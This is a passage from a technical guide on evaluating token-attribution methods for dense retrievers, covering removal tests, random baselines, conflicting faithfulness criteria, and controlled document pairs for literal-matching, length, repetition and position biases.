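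Under average pooling, deleting words that match the query worse than average raises the score, as described in the previous section, so both measures can be negative. In a classifier, negative comprehensiveness suggests that the explanation is wrong, but here the averaging alone may cause it. Replacing words with blanks instead of deleting them reduces this effect. Words with negative attributions need a separate run, in which removing them should raise the score.

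Removal tests check the attributions of words but not of word pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle add up each token's cells before they alter a text, so their test uses only the row and column totals. In the table for "cheap flights" and "cheap airfare", we could move 0.1 from "cheap"–"cheap" to "cheap"–"airfare" and 0.1 from "flights"–"airfare" to "flights"–"cheap". The totals would stay the same, but the strongest match would become "cheap" with "airfare". Testing a single cell requires the four-term difference for removing its two words.

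### Random tokens as a baseline

The random-word control from the previous section also works for sets of tokens. If removing the ten words selected by an attribution lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, and removing ten random words lowers it to 0.52, then nearly all of the first drop is damage that any removal of that size causes.

On the movie reviews in *ERASER*, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness of three attribution methods, at 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random tokens. The methods differed more clearly from random tokens on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.093 to 0.112 against 0.330. LIME did best on both measures, although its choices agreed less with human highlights than those of the other two methods. Basu and Chakraborty likewise found practically no correlation between agreement with people and faithfulness in three language models, so the fact that an attribution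 looks sensible to the user doesn't show that it is faithful.

Their procedure for the baseline is simple. For each text they draw 50 random sets with as many tokens as the top set, and count how often the top set retains more of the prediction. This percentage is the win rate. With $M$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as well as the top set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

In their illustration, the top tokens beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%, which they describe as strong faithfulness. If the other four sets matched or beat the top tokens, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is fairly weak evidence for a single text. The lowest possible p-value with 50 sets is about 0.02, so explaining one search result requires more sets per text than averaging over hundreds of texts.

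One study tested seven language models on four English tasks with two attribution methods, attention and gradients. When the other tokens were deleted, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations. Most of these rates were between 40% and 50%, only slightly worse than random. This is still a poor result, and the raw scores would not have revealed it. The gradient method accounted for most of the failures and often gave the highest attributions to function words at the start of a sentence.

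Basu and Chakraborty also compared the two measures on step-by-step reasoning by ten models, using a pass mark of 0.5 for raw comprehensiveness and 55% for the win rate. The verdicts differed in 44% of cases, nearly all of which passed on raw comprehensiveness but failed on the win rate. This counts against reading raw scores alone rather than against comprehensiveness itself, because Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 pass mark themselves and *ERASER* had already reported scores for random tokens.

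Random tokens may be too weak a baseline for a retriever, because many of them will be words like "the" and "of", and almost any method can find words that matter more. Drawing the random sets from words about as rare as the tokens with the highest attribution scores makes the test harder and more useful.

### Texts that nobody would write

If a document's score falls when it is reduced to its top ten words, the cause may be the missing words, or the encoder may handle word lists badly. Comparing against random sets of words helps because those are unnatural too, but it doesn't remove the problem, since some sets are more unnatural than others.

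Basu and Chakraborty tested how much the removal method affects the results. They either deleted the unwanted tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. For attention in a Llama 3.2 model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6%, worse than chance, with replacement. Such a large gap was unusual, but in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice of removal method moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold.

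On long film reviews, the difference was mostly reversed. The same model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a very damaged text. Long reviews seem more relevant to retrievers, which usually work with passages rather than single sentences. Replacement also keeps the length constant, so it avoids the reweighting that deletion causes under average pooling. However, the substitute words can match the query by accident, so the user would have to filter out the query's words and their close synonyms.

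Another method, F-Fidelity, trains the model further on altered texts until it handles them well. It therefore tests a slightly different model, as Basu and Chakraborty point out, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the retriever already in use. Running both kinds of removal on the unchanged model takes less compute. If the two agree, as they did at about 77% for a Qwen model on the sentence task, the strangeness of the texts probably doesn't determine the result.

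### Models with a known answer

Researchers can avoid altered texts by training a model on a rule so simple that the correct attributions are obvious. Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP this way by training a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network reproduced the counts almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.001. BiLRP recovered the matching digits better than three simpler methods. The closest, Hessian × Product, found most matches but added spurious negative cells.

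Vasileiou and Eberle made a harder version for text. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns, including proper nouns, two sentences share. In the correct matrix, only the cells that pair a noun with the same noun are filled. They measured agreement with the cosine between the correct matrix and each method's matrix:

| Method | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Raw token embeddings | 0.67 |
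| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

The raw embeddings are a useful baseline. They mostly pair identical words, whether or not the words are nouns, and that alone gives 0.67. Hessian × Product concentrated more on nouns but came out lower, and many of its cells were negative. Of the two attribution methods, only BiLRP improved on plain word matching.

An agreement of 0.81 still allows sizeable errors. Suppose only one of four cells should be nonzero, and a method assigns 0.8 to that cell and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the others. The cosine with the correct attribution is 0.8, even though the three wrong cells add up to 1.0.

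It's also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from BiLRP. On new sentence pairs, the model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.87, so they were typically off by nearly one noun. Sentences that share many nouns tend to share other words too, and the model may have learned to count some of those. BiLRP would then score lower even if it correctly showed what the model does. The digit test has less of this problem because its network got the counts almost exactly right on random sequences, but that network is much less like a real retriever.

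### How BiLRP and DecompX did in removal tests

Vasileiou and Eberle also tested BiLRP on ordinary sentence pairs. They started each text as a blank (a mask token for the BERT models) and restored its tokens from the highest attribution to the lowest, 4% at a time. At every step they measured the distance between the partial text's embedding and that of the full text. A good ordering brings the distance down early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. These are the areas for 1,379 pairs:

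| Model | Random order | Raw token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP was significantly better than every alternative in all four models. Hessian × Product was no better than a random order for BERT and SBERT, which is strong evidence against using plain gradients on such models. BiLRP's advantage over a random order ranged from 24% for BERT down to 7% for SGPT. SGPT is the only decoder of the four, so its result is the most relevant to current retrievers.

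The test measures how far a text's embedding moves, but an embedding can move a long way without changing the relevance score. For a query with embedding (1, 0), documents at (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.5) both have a dot product of 0.8, although they are 0.5 apart. The curves therefore show that BiLRP finds the words that shape a text's embedding, which may not be the words that matter for a particular query. A user can fix this by plotting the relevance score instead of the distance.

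DecompX has more impressive results, but they are for classification. Modarressi and colleagues masked growing fractions of the most important tokens and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. For sentiment in film reviews, the average drop was 0.627 with DecompX and 0.416 with the next best method. DecompX also led on sentence inference (0.703 against 0.579), question answering (0.453 against 0.381) and hate speech (0.612 against 0.469). When they kept only the top 10% of tokens in the sentiment task, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%.

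The reported margin over integrated gradients may be too large. Modarressi and colleagues ran integrated gradients with a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps. In a test on two retrievers, ten steps left some individual totals far from correct. Modarressi and colleagues also reduced each token's result to the length of its vector, which discards the sign, so a word that counted against the prediction could rank among the most important words for it. Their main results also lack a random baseline.

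In other experiments, leaving out the classifier's final layers worsened DecompX's results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the biases. A retriever has no such layers, but the query embedding plays a similar role because it determines which directions of the document embedding affect the score. This supports computing attributions for a specific query rather than measuring the size of each token's share of the document embedding. Leaving out the biases made only a slight difference, so the debatable rule for distributing them probably has little effect on which words rank highest.

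Hong and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DePass, a later decomposition method, and report that it beat other methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They again tested language models (Llama and Qwen2), not retrievers.

Tests that remove or restore words in order of attribution can also be unfair to some methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method that spreads credit over many words, and it did slightly worse than competing methods when words were restored in order. The paper's explanation is that many of the method's attributions are nearly equal, so a little noise can swap their order. This explanation favors the paper's own method, but it is plausible, and it would apply to retrievers that draw on most of a passage.

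### What the brightest cells leave out

A heatmap draws attention to its strongest cells, but they are an unreliable summary of the score. In the matrices of Möller and colleagues, the top 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

The spread is so wide because the cells were ranked by absolute value. If a pair scores 0.20 and its two strongest cells are 0.30 and −0.40, they sum to −50% of the score, and the weaker cells make up the other 150%. Percentages also vary widely when the score is close to zero, so dissimilar sentences may account for much of the spread. Bringing the standard deviation below 2 points required 92% of the cells.

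Möller and colleagues conclude that the model needs most of the token pairs for an accurate prediction. However, their figures describe only the attributions, since they did not remove any words to obtain them. An attribution method that assigned large values to many token pairs, which then cancelled out, would give similar figures even for a model that used only a few words.

These results seem to conflict with the DecompX result, where a tenth of the tokens was enough for nearly full accuracy, probably because the tasks differ. A classifier's output only has to fall on the right side of a boundary, and a few strong words can be enough for that. A similarity score has to be accurate to the second or third decimal place, because the scores of top-ranked documents may differ by that little. Highlighting the strongest cells can be enough to suggest what a match is about, but not to explain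 why one document scored 0.81 and another 0.79.

Under the heatmap, a display can easily show the total of the highlighted cells and separate totals for the remaining positive and negative cells. If the remaining totals are large, the reader knows that the highlighting is incomplete.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Even when all these tests run without trouble, they can rank two attributions differently, and more data won't resolve the disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model with four inputs, which we can think of as words. All four together score 20. Removing one word at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

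Three attributions are compared on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured using each attribution's top two words. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each word's attribution and the drop in score when that word is removed.

| Attributions to the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
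|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single word, but its top two words score only 1 when the others are removed. Removing either the third or the fourth word alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1.

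This can only happen because the words interact. If their contributions added up, the words whose individual removal lowers the score most would also be the best set to remove and the best set to keep, and all three criteria would favour the first attribution. A conflict between the criteria on a real retriever is therefore a sign that one number per word can't describe the score well.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is correct, because an attribution can mean that the score depends on these words, that these words are enough, or that the score will change by these amounts. In their main example, a bank must give an applicant the principal reasons for refusing a loan. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Two other factors independently add 3 and 2.5. Shapley values assign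 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the other two, even though correcting either of the first two would have helped the applicant most.

The argument is convincing for criteria that change the input, the only kind the paper covers. It also helps retrieval users choose a test. Comprehensiveness is the right test for a claim that a document would score lower without certain words. Sufficiency is better for a snippet meant to show why a document matched. Infidelity is the right test when the numbers are read as amounts, though most attributions are likely to do badly on it when words interact.

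### A short protocol

The following steps are feasible for a single query and document, and a user can automate them for a larger sample.

1. Decide what claim the attribution has to support. Choose the criterion and the number of top tokens before looking at the heatmap.
2. Check the sum against the right quantity for the method. For integrated Jacobians, double the number of steps and see whether the top tokens stay the same.
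3. Repeat any method that draws samples, such as LIME or Kernel SHAP, with at least five random seeds. DecompX, BiLRP and integrated Jacobians normally give the same result every time, so for them the seed matters only in step 6.
4. If the method uses a reference input, change it, for example from padding to the unknown-word token. Drop any word that is at the top with only one of them.
5. Compute the attributions with a second method that makes different assumptions. Integrated Jacobians and DecompX are a good combination. DecompX and BiLRP are not, because they hold the same parts of the encoder fixed.
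6. Remove the words that are left, once by deletion and once by replacement, and compare the drop in score with that for 200 random sets of equally rare words. Some attribution methods favour certain positions in a text, so draw the random words from similar positions. If the top words don't clearly beat the random sets both ways, don't present them as the reason for the score.

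## Testing for literal matching, repetition and length preferences

An attribution can pass all of these checks and still not show whether the retriever matched a word for its meaning or its spelling. To find out, the user has to score a second document that expresses the same meaning in different words.

### Identical words in the matrix

Literal matching appears in an attribution matrix as a high value in the cell where a query word meets the same word in the document. In the easy split of "cheap flights" and "cheap airfare", the cell for "cheap" and "cheap" is 0.25, half of the score. We can test this match by changing the document to "budget airfare". If the encoder gives "budget" the same vector as "cheap", (1, 0), the score stays at 0.5 and the retriever has not matched literally. If "budget" gets (0.6, 0), the score falls to 0.4, so 0.1 of the original score depended on the wording.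 The matrix for "cheap airfare" is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

Strong cells on identical words are also common in good results, because relevant documents usually share words with the query. A passage that answers a question about the Italian town of Leonessa will almost certainly contain "Leonessa". Vasileiou and Eberle ranked word pairs in biomedical sentences by their BiLRP attributions. For the sentence pairs that SBERT scored as most similar, the top word pairs included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". The model's errors were smallest for sentences that were actually similar, so matching words evidently worked well there. Its errors were larger for dissimilar sentences. For the sentence pairs it scored lowest, the top word pairs included "tumors" with "tumors" and "research" with "research", which two papers can share without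 reporting similar findings.

### Words that score high in any pair of questions

Möller and colleagues (2024) looked for literal matching across a whole dataset. They computed attribution matrices at layer 8 for 148,315 pairs of questions from Quora and collected every cell that paired a token with itself. They then averaged these values for each word that appeared at least 30 times.

In the off-the-shelf model, the words with the highest averages were "auckland" (0.737), "cambodia" (0.713) and "somme" (0.656). The standard deviation for "auckland" was only 0.045, so the word contributed nearly the same amount whatever else the questions contained. In the exact model, the top words were "2500" (0.399), "1500" (0.370) and "anger" (0.236). Punctuation and special tokens had the lowest averages in both models, near zero, and "the" averaged 0.007 in the off-the-shelf model.

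The rank correlation between the two models' word lists was high, at 0.81, but the models started from the same pretrained sentence encoder, and agreement about commas and brackets probably accounts for some of it. They agreed less about numbers. The highest-ranked number in the off-the-shelf model, "1500", was only 91st. The off-the-shelf values include the surplus from the padding references, so 0.737 is not a share of the score.

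These averages show that some shared words consistently contribute a lot. But BM25 also rightly gives "Auckland" far more weight than "the". The analysis included only cells that pair a word with itself, so it can't show whether a synonym would have scored lower.

In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers tested the score directly by putting one place name into two unrelated sentences, one about a puppy born there and one about how many hurricanes occur there each year. The off-the-shelf model scored the pair above 0.3 when the place was Auckland or Cambodia, 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA. The sentences were equally unrelated each time, so the choice of name alone changed the score by at least 0.17.

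### From sixty failures to controlled pairs

Fayyaz and colleagues used heatmaps to find suspects and then tested them. They first read DecompX heatmaps for 60 retrieval failures and noted what seemed to have gone wrong:

| Apparent problem | Failures | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Long document | 33 | 55% |
| Missing answer | 19 | 32% |
| Literal matching | 11 | 18% |
| Repetition | 6 | 10% |
| Numbers | 2 | 3% |
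| Position | 2 | 3% |

The counts add up to 73, so some failures had more than one label. One heatmap labelled as literal matching showed "esteban gomez" failing to match "estevao gomes". The researchers did not label successful retrievals for comparison. If 55% of successful retrievals also involved long documents, the 33 cases would not be evidence that length contributed to the failures.

The researchers built their tests from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns the triple into a query, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" For each query, they chose a text in which only one sentence, the evidence sentence, contains both the name in the query and the answer. They could then build documents from the evidence sentence and other sentences in the same text,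 knowing which of the others mention the name and that none of the others contains the answer.

Each test has 250 queries, with one pair of documents per query:

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Name variant | Uses the short form of the name, as the query does | Uses the long form |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two sentences that repeat the name | Evidence sentence and two sentences without the name |
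| Length | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence and the neutral sentences from the text |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Answer presence | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | A sentence with the name but no answer, then the same neutral sentences |

Both documents contain the answer in every test except the last.

The researchers compared the scores with a paired t-test. For each query, they subtracted the second document's score from the first's. With $\bar d$ as the average of these differences, $\sigma$ as their standard deviation and $n$ as the number of pairs,

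$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

Subtracting within each pair removes differences between queries, some of which get high scores with almost any document. If the differences within pairs average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10, 250 pairs give a t of about 3.2. If the true average difference were zero, t would be above 1.97 or below -1.97 less than 5% of the time.

The main tests covered six retrievers: Dragon+, Dragon-RoBERTa, RetroMAE, COCO-DR and two versions of Contriever, one trained without labelled queries and the other trained further on MS MARCO.

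### Names, repetition and length

In the name test, all six retrievers scored documents with the query's short form of a name higher than documents with the long form, with t between 13.3 and 17.2. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", one document used "Seyhun" and the other used "Houshang Seyhoun". The long form adds a word, so a preference for shorter documents could explain part of this result.

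But when the researchers put the long form in the query instead, documents with the long form scored higher, with t between 19.2 and 21.9. A general preference for either short or long names could explain one of these results but not both. This is good evidence that the retrievers respond to matching wording.

Whether that response is a mistake depends on the name. "NYC" and "New York City" mean the same place, so a good retriever should treat them alike. A text that mentions only "Seyhun" might be about someone other than Houshang Seyhoun, so a somewhat lower score is reasonable.

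In the repetition test, documents that repeated the name scored higher. In one pair, for a query about where the politician James Paul Maher was born, one document had two further sentences that named Maher, and the other had sentences that called him "he". The sentences also described different events, so the pairs didn't fully isolate repetition, as replacing the name with a pronoun in the same sentences would have done.

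*Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used 200 of these pairs per test on six retrievers, replacing the unsupervised Contriever with ColBERTv2. The average absolute t-statistic was 15.6 for length, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Position and repetition are nearly equal here, although Fayyaz and colleagues had described repetition as less of a problem.

The preference for short documents comes partly from average pooling. Suppose an evidence sentence has 20 tokens with an average match of 0.8, and we add 80 tokens with an average match of 0.3. If we ignore contextualisation, average pooling lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, although the document still contains the answer. Averaging can't fully explain the preference, since five of the six retrievers in Goyal and colleagues' study don't pool this way. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that a special token's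 vector also retains the evidence poorly when unrelated text surrounds it.

A preference for short documents is a fault when the shorter document doesn't contain the answer. When it does, someone who asks for a date of birth, for example, may be better off with one sentence than with a whole article.

### Position and the answer

The position pairs are the best controlled of the five, because both documents contain exactly the same sentences. All six retrievers gave lower scores when the evidence sentence came later, most clearly Dragon-RoBERTa and the fine-tuned Contriever. Training data seems to be a major cause, since *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) reports that balanced training examples reduced position sensitivity by 56–87%.

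The answer-presence test had mixed results. The two Dragon models had the highest positive t, so they usually scored the document with the answer higher. The unsupervised Contriever had a negative t. Fayyaz and colleagues overstate the case for the Dragon models when they write in their abstract that retrievers favour surface features "while ignoring the answer's presence".

It's also unclear what those models responded to. For the query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one document began by stating that Leonessa is twinned with Gonesse, and the other began with the town's location. The first contains the answer, "Gonesse", but it also contains "twinned", which expresses the relation in the query, so either word could have raised the score.

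Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, varied the answer and the relation separately in tests of eight retrievers, from DPR, an early BERT-based model, to Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For a query about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, one passage correctly gave India and the other gave Bulgaria. Across 1,000 such pairs per model, the passage with the usual answer scored higher in 62.5% of cases for DPR and 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The gap in scores tended to be larger when the underlying language model predicted the usual answer more strongly (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52).

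They then compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" with "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected country but doesn't answer the query. The second kind of passage scored higher in 36.6% of pairs for DPR and 65.0% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These retrievers often gave the expected answer more weight than the relation the query asked about.

Avigad and colleagues kept only cases in which the model already favoured the usual answer, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary searches. The Bulgarian passage is also false, so ranking it lower isn't clearly wrong. However, on a set of questions with several correct answers, the retrievers also favoured the answers familiar to the model.

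### Everything at once

Fayyaz and colleagues also combined the preferences in one test. One document, the foil, consisted of the name from the query twice and a sentence that mentioned that name without giving the answer. The other had the evidence sentence in the middle, with the same four sentences from an unrelated text both before and after it. For a question about the publisher of a video game, those four sentences described a town in Nigeria. They also ran this test on ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, two models that need more computation. ReasonIR-8B has 8 billion parameters and specialises in queries that require reasoning.

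| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher | t |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | −34.6 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | −41.5 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.8% | −42.3 |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% | −36.5 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | −40.9 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | −32.9 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | −21.0 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | −36.9 |

Even the best result is only 20 out of 250 pairs, but the test is deliberately harsh. Eight of the nine sentences in the answer document are about something else, and a retriever that has to summarise the document in one vector can hardly avoid representing the Nigerian town. The foil also differs from the answer document in length, repetition, position and topic together, so the result doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

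Still, the consequences are serious for a system that passes the top document to a language model. When the researchers gave the foil an extra sentence containing a false answer, five of the six original retrievers scored the foil above the true document in every pair, and the unsupervised Contriever did so in 98.8% of pairs. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the true document. Fayyaz and colleagues report that language models did 34% worse with the false document than with no document at all.

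Goyal and colleagues had a language model write a passage that might answer the query, then searched with that passage. This raised COCO-DR's score on this test from 2.0% to 20.0%, but RetroMAE's only from 0% to 2.8%.

### Why the counts and the tests disagree

Position appeared to be the problem in only two of the 60 failures, yet moving the evidence sentence lowered scores for every retriever. These results can both be right. The number of failures depends on how often the evidence is in an unfavorable position as well as on how much that lowers the score. Controlled pairs measure only the drop in score, because they put the evidence in such a position every time.

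Suppose the answer comes late in 4% of relevant documents, and the retriever misses half of those because of the answer's position. Suppose also that 60% of relevant documents are long, and the retriever misses a tenth of those because of their length. Position then causes misses for 2% of queries and length for 6%. Someone who inspects the failures will find three times as many caused by length, although a late answer is five times as likely as a long document to cause a miss. Inspecting failures may have understated the effect of position in the same way here, because Wikipedia articles usually introduce their subject at the start.

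Position effects, unlike document length, are also hard to see in a heatmap. A weak attribution near the end could be due to the word or to its position, and the heatmap doesn't show what the same sentence would have contributed at the beginning. The two position labels may therefore be an undercount.

The tests have the opposite weakness, because moving a sentence from first to last is the largest change in position a document allows. An operator deciding what to fix first needs the frequencies from real searches, but the controlled pairs are needed to show that a suspected cause has any effect.

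### What a t-statistic measures

The t statistic depends on the number of pairs and the consistency of the differences as well as their average size, so a t of 15.6 for length and 5.3 for position doesn't show that length matters three times as much. With 1,000 pairs instead of 250, t would be about twice as large for the same retriever. With 250 pairs, an average difference of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.002 gives a t of 15.8, while an average difference 25 times larger, 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a t of only 3.2.

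The value of t also does not show how often the order of two documents changes. In the combined test, Contriever and ReasonIR-8B had similar t values, −34.6 and −36.9, but Contriever scored the right document higher in one pair and ReasonIR-8B did so in 20.

Goyal and colleagues found a case where t is misleading. When a language model reworded the queries, the average absolute t across all four preferences fell from 8.72 to 4.02, which looks like a 54% reduction in bias. But the correlation between the scores and the position of the answer rose more than fourfold, from only 0.11, and the correlation with repetition roughly doubled. They attribute the drop in t to rewording making the scores noisier, which increases $\sigma$. The combined test supports this explanation, since rewording hardly helped on that test.

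It is more useful to report the average difference in score next to the typical gap between neighbouring search results. A drop of 0.01 is serious if neighbouring results are usually 0.002 apart, but negligible if they are 0.05 apart. Avigad and colleagues report the share of pairs in which one document outscored the other, which is also easy to interpret.

### Reading words from an embedding

Evidence for lexical reliance also comes from a method that involves neither attributions nor document pairs. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, translated embeddings back into words. BERT learned to fill in masked words with a final component, called a head, that turns a token's vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. DPR started out as BERT, so the researchers fed DPR's embeddings into BERT's old head:

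$$P(w) = \frac{\exp\big(v_w\cdot g(e)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\big(v_{w'}\cdot g(e)\big)}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of a query or passage, $v_w$ is BERT's vector for the word $w$, and $g$ is a small transformation inside the head. This method is called vocabulary projection. It might not have given sensible words, because DPR's training never used the head.

The researchers took questions typed by Google users and looked for the words each question shared with a passage that answers it. After retrieval training, 63% of the shared words were among the top 20 in the question's projection and 53% in the passage's, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before this training. Retrieval training thus made shared words much more prominent in the embeddings.

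The projections also contained words that were not in the question, so the embedding captured more than the literal wording. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, they included "justices" and the answer, "nine".

A high rank in the projection shows that the head can read a word from the embedding, but not that the word affects the score. The paper's failure analysis comes closer to showing an effect. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", the word "michael" ranked low in the projection of the right passage, and DPR didn't find the passage. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. Among questions for which BM25 found a correct passage, the words shared by the question and passage ranked much lower when DPR missed the passage.

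They then built a vector from each text's words, giving rare words more weight, and added it to the text's embedding. On simple questions about named people and things, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 rose from 49.7% to 65.4% for DPR and from 57.6% to 68.5% for the stronger S-MPNet.

These retrievers therefore had too little information about exact words for such questions, nearly the opposite of the problem in the name test. A retriever can have both problems, losing information about some names and matching others too literally. If a heatmap shows no strong cell for a rare name that appears in both texts, token amnesia is a likely reason.

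### Newer retrievers

Most of these results are for retrievers of BERT's size, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

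Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, which weakens the case that shared wording causes errors in retrievers in general. The models did much worse when the distractor changed only a colour or size, or who did what to whom. Neither kind of distractor tests two forms of the same name, so these results don't show whether the name result of Fayyaz and colleagues holds for these models.

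The failures can be extreme on texts designed to cause them. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 mathematics problems for disguised versions of the same problem, among decoys that looked like the query but had different mathematics. In one case, a decoy that differed from the query only in a reversed inequality scored 0.860, while the true match, with renamed variables, scored 0.821. With the heaviest disguise, neither Google's gemini-embedding-001 nor Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the true match first for any of the 500 queries. In at least 95% of misses, the top-ranked problem was closer in wording to the query than the true match was.

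Rashid and Kellis found a similar pattern in records of simulated household tasks, where the goal was to find another task of the same type. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked a correct record first for 75.4% of queries when that record could involve the same object as the query. When the record had to involve a different object, the figure was 17.8%, compared with 15.3% for a random choice.

They also re-sorted the top ten results by surface similarity alone, measured as the average of word overlap, character-by-character similarity and similarity in length. This made the results worse for mathematics at the lighter disguise and better for household tasks. The benchmark's builders had planted misleading wording in one collection but not in the other. A retriever's rate of lexical errors therefore depends on the collection, and a test full of misleading wording will make any retriever look more literal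 than it is in ordinary use.

In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested a search for classical Arabic poems by editing the queries instead of the documents. They rewrote the quoted words by hand in 79 queries that quoted a poem. The share of queries with the right poem in the top five fell from 100% to 64.6% for BM25, a keyword system, and from 86.1% to 67.1% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest dense retriever. Qwen3 therefore depended on exact wording, but much less than BM25 did. Another dense model, gte, lost 38 percentage points, slightly more than BM25. Poetry is an unusual case because a paraphrase can lose more of a verse than of a factual sentence.

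### From a heatmap pattern to a controlled pair

To test a pattern in a heatmap, a user can make two copies of a document that differ only in the suspected cause:

| Pattern in the heatmap | Change to one copy | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cells on identical words | Replace the shared word with a synonym or another form of the name | Length, position and number of mentions |
| Several strong columns for one name | Replace the later mentions with pronouns | All other words |
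| Weak attributions across a long document | Remove sentences that have nothing to do with the query | The evidence sentence and its place at the start |
| Strong columns mostly near the beginning | Move the evidence sentence to the end | The sentences themselves |
| Weak column for the answer | Replace the answer with a less familiar but equally correct one | The rest of the sentence |

For literal matching, the full procedure is as follows.

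1. Write the pattern down as a prediction. "The retriever relies on the word 'cheap'" is too vague. "Replacing 'cheap' with 'budget' in the document will lower the score" is something a test can contradict.
2. Make the change, and ask someone who hasn't seen the scores whether both documents answer the query equally well. Discard the pair if they don't.
3. Make the same change in the query, so that there are two queries and two documents. With A and B as the two wordings, compute

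$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(q_A,d_A) - s(q_A,d_B) - s(q_B,d_A) + s(q_B,d_B)\big]$$

This is the average advantage of matching wording. If the four scores, in order, are 0.70, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.66, the advantage is 0.07. A general preference for "cheap" over "budget" in either text cancels out.
4. Replace a word that the query doesn't contain with a synonym, choosing a word about as rare as the one under test. If this changes the score just as much, the retriever is sensitive to any edit, and the result has little to do with literal matching.
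5. Repeat the test on at least 100 other queries from ordinary searches. Leave out the failures that suggested the idea, because unusually low scores tend to improve on any second test.
6. Report the average difference with a confidence interval, and the share of pairs in which the matching wording scored higher. Then put each version of the document into the real index in turn and record its rank.
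7. Count how often this mismatch in wording occurs in real searches. If changing the form of a name moves a document from rank 3 to rank 15, but only one query in a thousand uses a different form from the document, other problems probably deserve attention first.

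## Testing for position effects

A heatmap's strongest columns may fall near the start of a document for three reasons. The relevant content may simply come first, as it does in most news stories. The retriever may give more weight to early text, so the same passage would score lower if it appeared later. Or the attribution method may assign higher values to early tokens, regardless of how the retriever treats them. Only a position bias in the retriever makes search results worse, so it helps to know which cause applies.

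### Attribution share and token share

The measurement starts by splitting the document into segments, such as sentences, and comparing each segment's share of the attribution with its share of the tokens. If $\phi_j$ is the column total for token $j$, and segment $k$ has $n_k$ of the document's $n$ tokens, the ratio is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{j\in k}\phi_j \,\big/\, \sum_{j}\phi_j}{n_k/n}$$

A ratio of 1 means the segment gets as much attribution as its length predicts. If negative attributions bring the total close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and it's better to report the positive and negative amounts separately.

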